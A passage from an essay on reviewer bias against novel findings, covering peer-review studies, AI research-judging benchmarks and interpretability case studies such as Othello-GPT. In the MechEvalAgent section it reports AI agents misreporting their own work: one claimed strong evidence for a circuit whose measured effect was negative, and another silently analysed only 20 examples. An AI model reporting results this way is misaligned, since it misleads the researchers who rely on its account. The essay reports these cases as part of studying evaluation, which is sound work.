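Another possibility is that reviewers dislike risk, and novel plans tend to look risky. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to score two short summaries of invented proposals. Both summaries presented the idea as quite novel. One proposal had no weaknesses, and the other had a shaky research plan, an inexperienced lead scientist, or both. When only the scientist was a concern, 65% of reviewers gave the riskier proposal a worse overall score. The share rose to 79% when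 only the plan was a concern, and to 88% when both were.

Innovation ratings also had almost no connection to the overall scores of the risky proposals. For the flawless proposal, each point by which a reviewer marked down innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24, with the other ratings held equal. For the risky proposals, this factor was between about 0.85 and 1.23, where 1 means no connection. The difference can't be a penalty for novelty itself, because the idea was equally novel in every proposal. It would hurt novel work if novel proposals have more visible weaknesses, which seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

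### Where novel papers end up

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied all the research articles from 2001 in Web of Science, a large index of journals. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Highly novel articles tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected (impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles). These articles also took longer to gain recognition, but in the long run were more likely to be among the 1% most cited.

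That pattern could arise because leading journals turned away good novel papers, or because authors chose less prominent journals themselves. The data contain only published papers, so they don't show which happened. Novel articles also varied more in how well they did, so an editor who avoided them would have missed some failures as well as some successes. The extra citations came from other fields, and the articles' own fields did not cite them significantly more. If reviewers mostly come from a paper's own field, they may be the people least likely to see its value.

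Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, as Physics Today reported in *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers.

The three journals rejected all of the top 14 papers, but this is little evidence that they were averse to exceptional work, because they rejected 92% of the 819 papers that eventually appeared somewhere. If they had chosen their 62 papers at random, they would still have rejected all 14 about a third of the time, and on average they would have accepted only one. The journals clearly failed to spot the exceptional papers. They did better with ordinary papers, since the 62 they accepted had more citations on average than the 757 they rejected.

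Editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them out for review, so peer reviewers weren't responsible for most of these decisions. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, objects to blaming peer review for such cases. Bloom was an editor at the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, and says it selects papers for things like their potential effect on clinical practice, not for future citations. Highly cited papers also aren't necessarily novel.

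Rejection is usually a bad sign for a paper's later influence. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that previously rejected papers received, on average, 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them.

### Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

The main evidence against a penalty is the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues. They obtained confidential review files for 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and for 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. Like Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, they measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list, but they counted rare combinations as well as new ones. For each pair of journals they calculated

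$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation of expected}}$$

"Observed" is the number of papers that cited both journals that year. "Expected" is the average number after randomly shuffling the citations while keeping each journal's total the same. A pair that researchers seldom combine gets a low $z$. A manuscript's novelty depends on its more unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its $z$ values), and its conventionality depends on its typical pairs (the median). A paper can therefore be both novel and conventional if most of its references are standard and a few are unusual.

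Journals accepted manuscripts in the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than those in the least novel fifth, and manuscripts in the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than those in the least conventional. The overall acceptance rate was 32%. Papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best, though *Cell*'s editors preferred less conventional work.

The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. Across all the journals with data, reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty. Among papers with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* the gap was 18 points. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, so requiring consensus among reviewers wouldn't have hurt novel work in particular. However, manuscripts that cited an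 unusually wide range of journals did worse, which may reflect a bias against interdisciplinary work.

The study's biggest weakness is missing data on rejections. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly calculated novelty from the published version of a paper, so they had to leave out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't trace to a later publication. At *Cell* this was about half of the rejections. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 novel and 1,000 conventional manuscripts and accepts 200 of each. If half of the rejected conventional papers are missing from the data, their acceptance rate appears to be 200 out of 600, or 33%. If 60% of the rejected novel papers are missing, their rate appears to be 200 out of 520, or 38%. The journal would appear to favour novelty by 5 points even though it accepted both kinds at the same rate. Nobody knows whether rejected novel papers are missing more often,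 and the difference would have to be much larger than in this example to explain the 18-point gap at *Cell*.

### Why grants and papers might differ

Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty for novelty and Teplitskiy and colleagues found a bonus, but both could be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers like ideas that change their minds, which have to be ideas they initially doubt. Grant applicants have no results yet to overcome those doubts, so reviewers favour safer proposals. Researchers who submit a finished paper can show reviewers the evidence.

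This matches the earlier calculation, in which a surprising claim's chance of being true rose from 5% to 46% after one positive test and to 93% after two. A grant reviewer has to decide before any test, when the chance is still 5%. Interpretability papers usually come with results, so journals are probably the better comparison, although someone who needs funding for an unusual project still has to convince grant reviewers.

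### Unusual references and unwelcome results

None of these studies measured whether a paper contradicted what its reviewers believed. An interpretability paper that borrowed a technique from neuroscience to show that name mover heads copy names would count as novel because it cited an unusual mix of work, even though its conclusion is what people in the field expect. A paper reporting that GPT-2 small can do without its name movers would probably cite the same work as other papers on circuits, so it would count as conventional.

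The measure may even be lowest for the papers that matter most here, those that dispute an accepted result, because they have to cite the literature that supports it. Keyword pairs have the same problem, since "attention heads" and "indirect object identification" appear together whether a paper confirms the published circuit or refutes it.

The bonus that Teplitskiy and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that journals welcome unusual combinations of ideas, at least when the rest of the paper is familiar. But both the bonus and the penalty in the grant competition are weak evidence about how reviewers treat findings that contradict accepted belief.

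### Would another committee agree?

Machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at peer-reviewed conferences. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, tested how consistent its review process was. They gave a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

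Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An earlier experiment with 166 papers, in 2014, had similar results.

The organisers also calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

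| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same, if decisions were random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 51% | 77% |
| 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

The top row contains only papers that a committee chose for a talk or special mention. Even for these papers, the committees did only slightly better than chance.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. According to *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the organisers' earlier account, committee leaders said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in the remaining 7%, they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

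### Noise and bias

The NeurIPS experiment measured noise, which is the part of a decision that depends on who happens to review the paper. Bias is a tendency that reviewers share. One can write a reviewer's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} - \text{penalty for surprise} + \text{noise}$$

The noise differs between reviewers and averages out over many of them. The penalty stays the same however many reviewers there are.

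An experiment with two committees can't detect a penalty that both committees apply. Suppose 100 papers are correct but surprising, and each committee independently has a 50% chance of accepting each one. The committees will disagree on about 50 papers. Now suppose a shared dislike of surprises lowers that chance to 10%. They will disagree on only about 18, because both will reject most of the papers. The review process would look more consistent, even though it would be rejecting far more good papers.

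Authors can also overcome noise by resubmitting. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance each time has an 88% chance of getting in somewhere within three attempts, compared with only 27% for a paper with a 10% chance each time. Adding reviewers would reduce noise, and drawing lots among borderline papers would make the randomness explicit, but neither would remove a bias that reviewers share.

This makes the usual anecdotes about rejected papers hard to interpret. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a 2025 position paper, lists several important papers that conferences rejected or nearly rejected. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. ICLR, another leading conference, at first rejected Adam, which became a standard algorithm for training networks. NeurIPS also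 rejected one of ICLR's best papers of 2025 a year earlier, when its content was much the same. If rerunning the review process would replace half of the accepted papers, such rejections should be common even if no reviewer is biased against novelty.

Some evidence also suggests that earlier rejections don't ruin a paper's chances. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process (2020)* found that papers posted online more than three months before the ICLR deadline did better than newer ones in each of four years. Many of the older papers had probably been rejected by another conference first. Reviewers may not have known about those rejections, so the result doesn't rule out the rejection cascades that Bikhchandani and colleagues described, but it does suggest that such cascades aren't dominant at ICLR.

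### Do reviewers recognise disruptive papers?

ICLR publishes the reviews of both rejected and accepted papers, so researchers can compare review scores with a paper's later influence. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, did this for 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025. Huang asked whether reviewers gave higher scores to papers that turned out to be disruptive, meaning that later researchers built on them and left the older work behind. The paper that introduced the transformer is a typical example, because many researchers then moved away from earlier kinds of network.

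Huang's main measure uses the network of citations between ICLR papers. A program follows random paths through the citations and learns two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each paper. The past vector $p$ represents the earlier work that the paper builds on, and the future vector $f$ represents its place in the work that builds on it. The measure compares their directions:

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{f \cdot p}{|f|\,|p|}$$

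$\Delta$ is close to 0 when later papers draw on the same older work as the paper itself, because the two vectors then point in similar directions. It increases as later papers draw on different work, and equals 1 when the vectors are at right angles.

The correlation between average review score and disruptiveness was −0.003, practically zero, whereas a penalty for disruptive work should have made it clearly negative. Among the 22,302 papers that Huang could measure, accepted papers had an average $\Delta$ of 0.760 and rejected ones 0.762. Reviewers therefore neither rewarded nor penalised disruptive work.

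The measure may partly explain the null result. When Huang changed how the program generated its random paths, the new ranking of individual papers had a slightly negative correlation with the original one. A ranking that unstable is unlikely to correlate well with anything. It still carries some information, since in the original run it put a highly cited paper above a less cited one 83% of the time. But it scored some papers that clearly shaped their field low because they extended existing work without replacing it.

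Reviewers seem able to recognise some kinds of influence. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* found a correlation of 0.58 between ICLR scores and citations in 2017, though it had fallen to 0.47 by 2020.

Huang also reports that reviewers undervalue papers that connect separate topics. The evidence is the gap between a paper's rank for disruptiveness and its rank for review score. But if the two ranks are unrelated, any group of disruptive papers will show this gap, even if reviewers treat it the same as every other group. Showing a penalty would require evidence that the papers scored lower than they deserved.

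A correlation near zero could also result from two opposite effects that cancel out across thousands of papers. According to its 2027 policies, ICLR judges papers on whether convincing evidence supports their claims and on whether the finding is "new, unexpected, and important". An unexpected finding should rate higher for significance, but reviewers may ask for more evidence before they believe it.

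### Agreement without new information

After the first round of reviews, authors reply and reviewers discuss the paper. The reviewers' scores usually move closer together. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker asked whether this makes the decisions better in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (November 2026).

At ICLR 2025, the scores that two reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of 0.15 before the discussion and 0.33 afterwards. Reviewers raised 30% of the scores and lowered 1.5%, and those who had been more negative than their colleagues were the most likely to change their scores. When a paper had one low score and the others were similar to each other, the conference accepted it 53% of the time if that reviewer raised the score and 19% of the time if the score stayed low.

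A reviewer might raise a score because the authors answered an objection, or just to fall into line. The scores don't reveal which. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore simulated what conformity alone would do:

1. They created papers of known quality and gave them first-round scores that were as noisy as the real ones.
2. They changed each score in the way that real reviewers had changed theirs, given the same starting score and a similar distance from the other reviewers. The simulated reviewers learned nothing new about the paper.
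3. They accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average scores, and checked how many of these were truly in the top 32%.

Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, which is more than half of the real increase. But the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. With the scores from 2024, that share fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. About half of the papers that the changes removed from the list belonged on it, compared with a third of their replacements. Reviewers who moved towards their colleagues discarded some of their own evidence, as people do in a cascade.

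Real discussions may do better, because authors sometimes correct a reviewer's mistake. The NeurIPS experiment partly tests this. If discussion brought reviewers closer to the truth about a paper, it should also have brought two separate committees closer to each other. The correlation between their average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

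Reviewers who scored a paper much higher than the other reviewers rarely lowered their scores, which is encouraging for unusual papers. In 2025, only about one in twenty of the scores at least 2.5 points above the others came down.

This study can't detect a bias against novelty either. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, in effect the average of very many independent reviews. If every reviewer disliked surprising results, surprising papers would count as low in quality, and rejecting them would count as a success.

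### Interpretability papers

No study appears to have measured whether reviewers penalise novel findings in interpretability. The large studies of ICLR treat the conference as a whole. For instance, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analysed over 28,000 submissions in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* and found that factors other than scientific novelty significantly affect acceptance, but this finding doesn't separate surprising results from expected ones in any field.

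Huang's data come closest because they include 572 papers on explainable AI, which overlaps with interpretability, but Huang gives no separate result for that topic. It is not among the ten most undervalued or ten most overvalued topics, so its average gap must lie between those two lists, somewhere from −0.21 to +0.05, where a positive number means undervalued. Reviewers therefore did not mark the topic down much by this flawed measure, though they could still have been hard on papers within it that contradicted accepted results.

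ICLR's public reviews would allow a more direct study. Researchers could compare the scores of interpretability submissions that contradict a published finding with the scores of those that confirm one. It would be hard to ensure that the evidence in both groups was equally strong. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper, with identical methods and opposite results.

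## Do AI judges inherit the consensus they are measured against?

AI agents can now propose research projects, run the experiments and write up the results, and they produce more than people have time to read. So developers want AI systems to do some of the judging too, such as deciding which proposals deserve computing time and whether a finished study holds up. Someone has to test such a judge on cases with a known right answer before developers rely on it.

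Most research judgements can't be checked against a known answer. Finding out which of two projects is better would require carrying out both, and even then people might disagree about which result matters more. Some AI safety research concerns systems that don't exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE* that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. An AI judge's score is then the share of cases in which it agrees with people.

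### Two judges with the same score

Suppose an AI judge picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs. Experts have already labelled the pairs, and their labels are right for 70 of them. The AI agrees with the labels on 60 pairs, so it scores 60%. Two very different judges could get this score:

| | Worse judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label, both right | 30 | 60 |
| Agrees with the label, both wrong | 30 | 0 |
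| Disagrees, and the label is right | 40 | 10 |
| Disagrees, and the AI is right | 0 | 30 |
| Score against the labels | 60% | 60% |
| Pairs the AI gets right | 30% | 90% |

Between these extremes, if the AI's mistakes were independent of the experts', a score of 60% would mean that it was right about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would score only 70%, less than one that imitated the experts' mistakes. The same problem arises with an imperfect reference circuit.

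### How TASTE gets researchers to agree

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

1. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection left three proposals for each of 45 questions.
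2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, and each rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each researcher revised their scores. Including the discussion, a researcher had about ten minutes per proposal.
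4. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a test item only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the right answer. No proposal could appear more than ten times, which left 92 items.

To see whether each step helped, they compared researchers' preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. This is how often the two sides agreed about proposals for the same question, before the two-point rule:

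| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement. The often-quoted rise from 53% to 68% also depends on excluding everyone who wasn't strongly confident. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 12 points, and some of the rise may be luck. But the rise can't come from one researcher giving in to another, as in the simulation of ICLR discussions, because the other pair never heard the arguments. With the two-point rule, estimated agreement on the final items reached 77%.

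These figures can be converted into accuracy if the researchers' errors are independent. Two researchers who are each right with probability $p$ then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If researchers agree 53% of the time, the estimate is that each researcher is right 62% of the time. That estimate rises to 80% at 68% agreement and to 87% at 77% agreement. These estimates are too high if the researchers share mistaken beliefs about which techniques work.

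### What the filter removes

Some of what the filter removes is noise. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6%, both had found the text confusing. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. In these cases, a dissenter might have had good reason to disagree. Leaving these cases out makes the answer key more reliable but less useful for testing how a judge handles dissent.

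Unusual proposals were also less likely to reach the researchers, because Baig and colleagues used similarity to the human-written proposals as a stand-in for quality when choosing the final three for each question. They say this made the proposals better, in their own judgement, but less novel. The instructions asked researchers for preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, and one of them supplied 38, so a model could do well by learning the tastes of two people.

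There is also evidence that the answer key doesn't penalise novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel relative to the existing literature. The models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, so the researchers tended to prefer the proposal the models judged more novel. They also tended to prefer the one the models thought would be harder to complete. The models' own preferences had almost no consistent connection with novelty. These results don't show how the researchers would treat a proposal that contradicted their beliefs, and the selection had already removed some of the most unusual proposals.

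The filter also didn't require everyone to agree with the answer. The other pair's scores gave a clear majority for 79 items, and that majority went against the answer key in 16 of them.

### Scores near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from 41% to 60%. If 19 people answered the 92 items by tossing coins, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The overall spread of the models' scores also matches what coin tossing would produce.

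Anthropic's Fable 5, the top model, may have done better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. It judged 69% of pairs correctly when the proposals were written for different questions, but only 31% when they were written for the same question. A bias probably lowered its score on the same-question pairs, because models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

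Newer models did no better than older ones in the tests that Baig and colleagues ran. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, scored 51% and 48%, while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. These scores don't support the idea that the newest models are better judges than the researchers, even though a better judge would also disagree with the researchers sometimes. With 92 items, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so a model slightly below 50% may be no different from one slightly above it. A bias like the one towards direct answers could also push a model below chance. A perfect judge would score below 50% only if the researchers were wrong more often than right, which seems unlikely on pairs they felt strongly about.

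To show that a model's judgement was better than the researchers', someone would have to carry out the projects they disagreed about. So far, models have hardly learned to reproduce the researchers' preferences, so they can't have picked up much of a consensus from this test. That could change if developers use the test to choose between training methods, which Baig and colleagues suggest as its most immediate use. Developers would then favour whichever method made a model agree more with those researchers, including where the researchers are wrong.

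### Reviewers and published papers as the answer key

The answers in *TASTE* come from a few researchers who scored proposals for the benchmark. Other benchmarks use judgements that a research community has already made. For example, *TastyBench* tests whether a model can predict which of 38 papers gained citations fastest, so a correct paper that nobody noticed would count as a bad one.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure AI judges against peer reviewers' scores. They extracted 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions and removed the results. A plan counted as sound if reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of 3 or more, and as unsound if the average was 2 or less. They left out papers whose reviewers disagreed widely. Twelve language models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

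| | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Instructions to reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The stricter instructions made the models reject more plans, both sound and unsound, without making them better at telling the two apart. If a surprising plan looks less clearly strong than a familiar one, a judge this strict would often reject it even when it is sound.

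The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, so a dislike of surprising results could have lowered some of their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. So reviewers' reactions to results don't fully explain the models' leniency, although only one expert judged each plan.

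In *IdeaTaste*, the answer key is what a research community did next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write over 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using only papers published up to the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with papers that people in those areas published in 2026. Each proposal or paper has five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model decides which parts match, and a part gets the weight

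$$w = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. If half of the papers share a type of contribution with another paper, that part has a weight of 1. If one in 16 shares a research plan, that part has a weight of 4.

On average, the models' proposals covered only 18% as much of the 2026 work as other human papers did. The models were much better at identifying the problems people were working on than at proposing the same approaches. An excellent idea that no community pursued scores zero, so the benchmark appears to penalise novelty by design.

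Zhong and colleagues saw this problem and asked experts to rate proposals and published papers without telling them which were which. The experts gave the worst ratings to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these ideas were weaker, rather than opportunities people had overlooked. This is evidence against the suspicion that ideas with low matching scores are mostly good.

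The experts' ratings are independent of the matching score in that the experts judged the proposals directly and did not count matches. The ratings are less independent if the experts share the beliefs that led their community to ignore those ideas. Zhong and colleagues found the largest gap between AI proposals and human papers in expected success, which is a forecast and can be wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier work by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage when researchers carried out the ideas.

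The ratings are also averages. Most ideas that nobody pursues are probably bad, for the same reason that most surprising claims are false, so we would expect a low average even if a few of the ideas were excellent. Testing a random sample of the unmatched ideas would be a better check than asking more experts to rate them.

### Running the experiments

Some benchmarks test ideas by carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test chooses the experiments, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. After at most 40 hours of computing on one processor, a program scores the solution on data the model under test never saw.

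Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The uncertainty is large, and the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. No one had to agree with the model's choices for them to count, so a strange experiment that improved the solution earned full credit.

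This works because each problem comes with a number to improve. Nobody has such a number for whether an explanation of GPT-2 small is right. *TasteVal* also supplies the problems, so a model gets no credit for asking a question nobody else had thought of.

In *rTaste*, agents choose their own questions. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model working alone or as a team of copies proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold it had set in advance, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, even those ranked last. The results showed whether the predictions were right but not which experiments had been worth running, so three AI auditors judged that without human labels.

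The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no clear evidence that they were better than taking whichever experiment an agent had written down first. The auditors didn't seem to dislike unexpected ideas. Experiments that extended the original paper in non-obvious ways were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, even though their results passed the threshold less often.

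Two of the auditors were models that had also proposed experiments, so their approval may partly reflect preferences that AI models share. On one of the papers, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, both alone and in teams. If models' judgments are this similar too, agreement among three of them is little more evidence than the approval of one.

### An agent that reruns interpretability studies

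An AI judge can also check a study instead of giving an opinion on it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability study, reruns its code, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or other models. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code runs and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They tried it on 30 studies, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people.

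In one study, an AI agent tried to reproduce the circuit for the Mary sentence. The agent reported that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat conclusions they remember from published work. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion matched the literature would have approved the report.

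To validate MechEvalAgent, Bai and colleagues compared it with three human evaluators, all authors of the paper. Each study had one human evaluator, who used the same checklist and also tried to rerun the code. This took 2.2 hours on average. The human evaluators and the agent agreed on more than 80% of the answers. When the agent could not run the code, or could read only the report, agreement dropped to about 45%.

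The disagreements are more informative than the 80% agreement. The human evaluators found 87 problems, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these plus 51 others. If the human list were the answer key, 51 of MechEvalAgent's 118 findings, or 43%, would count as false alarms. But anyone can check many of them by running the code. In one case, an agent's report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the full model's. MechEvalAgent reran the analysis, got 0.72, and flagged the difference, while the human evaluator had reported no problem. Bai and colleagues then found that the difference arose because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

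The evaluators, who had built the system, gave MechEvalAgent's assessments average ratings above 4.7 out of 5 after seeing its reasons. These ratings are still opinions, but about specific evidence. Some of the extra problems the agent reported were trivial or debatable, such as the arguably redundant copying of a block of code instead of reusing it. The agent also missed 20 problems that people found, including a report that presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its average over the full set of tasks.

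This approach helps novel findings because a result can pass without resembling a published one. But the checklist also includes a test of whether a finding extends to another model, which a correct finding about a quirk of one model would fail.

### Language models as paper reviewers

Most AI reviewing systems read the paper without running anything. Bai and colleagues recount that Liang and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's reviews overlapped with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlapped with each other. A model can achieve this by raising common objections, so the overlap shows that its reviews are typical but not that they are right. The same work found that GPT-4 was about a tenth as likely as people to comment on novelty.

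A model that seldom mentions novelty may still be influenced by it, but there is little evidence on how. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Sinhahajari and colleagues in which AI judges and experts disagree about which ideas are novel. The leniency in *SoundnessBench* would help a correct but surprising proposal, but it would help a flawed one nearly as much, so it isn't a preference for novelty. AI reviewers also aren't always lenient. MechEvalAgent gave studies failing grades too often when it could read only the report.

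AI reviewers could also make a shared bias harder to escape. Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but if every conference relied on the same model, and that model undervalued the finding, resubmitting would help very little.

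## Which unexpected findings held up, and which failed?

Review scores and AI ratings show how judges reacted to a paper, but not whether its claims were true. To learn that, we need surprising findings that other researchers later tested. Four interpretability papers have had enough follow-up to be useful. Each made several claims, some of which held up better than others.

It is also hard to establish what researchers expected beforehand. The main evidence is how papers from the time describe the prevailing view, and authors challenging a view have a reason to make it sound more settled than it was.

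### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The model's only task was to predict a legal next move, and it was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

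Researchers at the time disagreed about whether language models rely only on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations in the text, or also model whatever produced the text. Li and colleagues cite philosophical and mathematical arguments for the first view and studies that suggested the second, including one of a network that seemed to keep track of a chessboard.

Li and colleagues first ruled out plain memorisation. They trained another network on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still made an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

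Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's internal values. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of those values, were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, had an error rate of just 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Finally, the researchers edited the internal values until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear way.

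The first conclusion held up, but the second was overturned after about a year. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. A linear probe then read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the old labels.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour $c$, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

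$$c = m \times t$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can only add multiples of them, and no such sum equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. The linear probes therefore failed because of the labels Li and colleagues trained them on.

Nanda and colleagues also repeated the editing experiment by adding a single vector to the internal values at each layer. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 with the original editing method and 2.72 with no edit. Nanda and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier paper. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers.

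In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg asked how much of the board a simple program could predict without working out which discs had changed colour. The program had the moves so far, including who had played on each square and how long ago, but no way to simulate the flips. The table compares the program's accuracy with that of new probes on the original network.

| Labels | Program without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
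|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

With the old labels, the linear probe did worse than a program that never looked inside the network, so its score is no evidence of a board. To compare the others, Garg calculated how much of the gap between the simple program and a perfect score each probe closed:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{program}}{1 - \text{program}}$$

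The result is 45% for the nonlinear probe with the old labels and 92% for the linear probe with the new ones. (Both figures are probably underestimates, because Garg trained the probes on less data than the original researchers did.) An untrained network was therefore a rather lenient baseline in 2022, but the main finding also holds up against the stricter baseline.

Even so, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a simpler way to find legal moves when few empty squares are left.

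Expectations helped in this case. Many interpretability researchers suspected that networks store features as directions, which a linear probe can read, although Nanda and colleagues called this hypothesis controversial. Anyone who held it had a reason to doubt the nonlinear claim and look for better labels. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes with the obvious labels would have concluded that the model did not represent the board, and might never have published.

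### Days arranged in a circle

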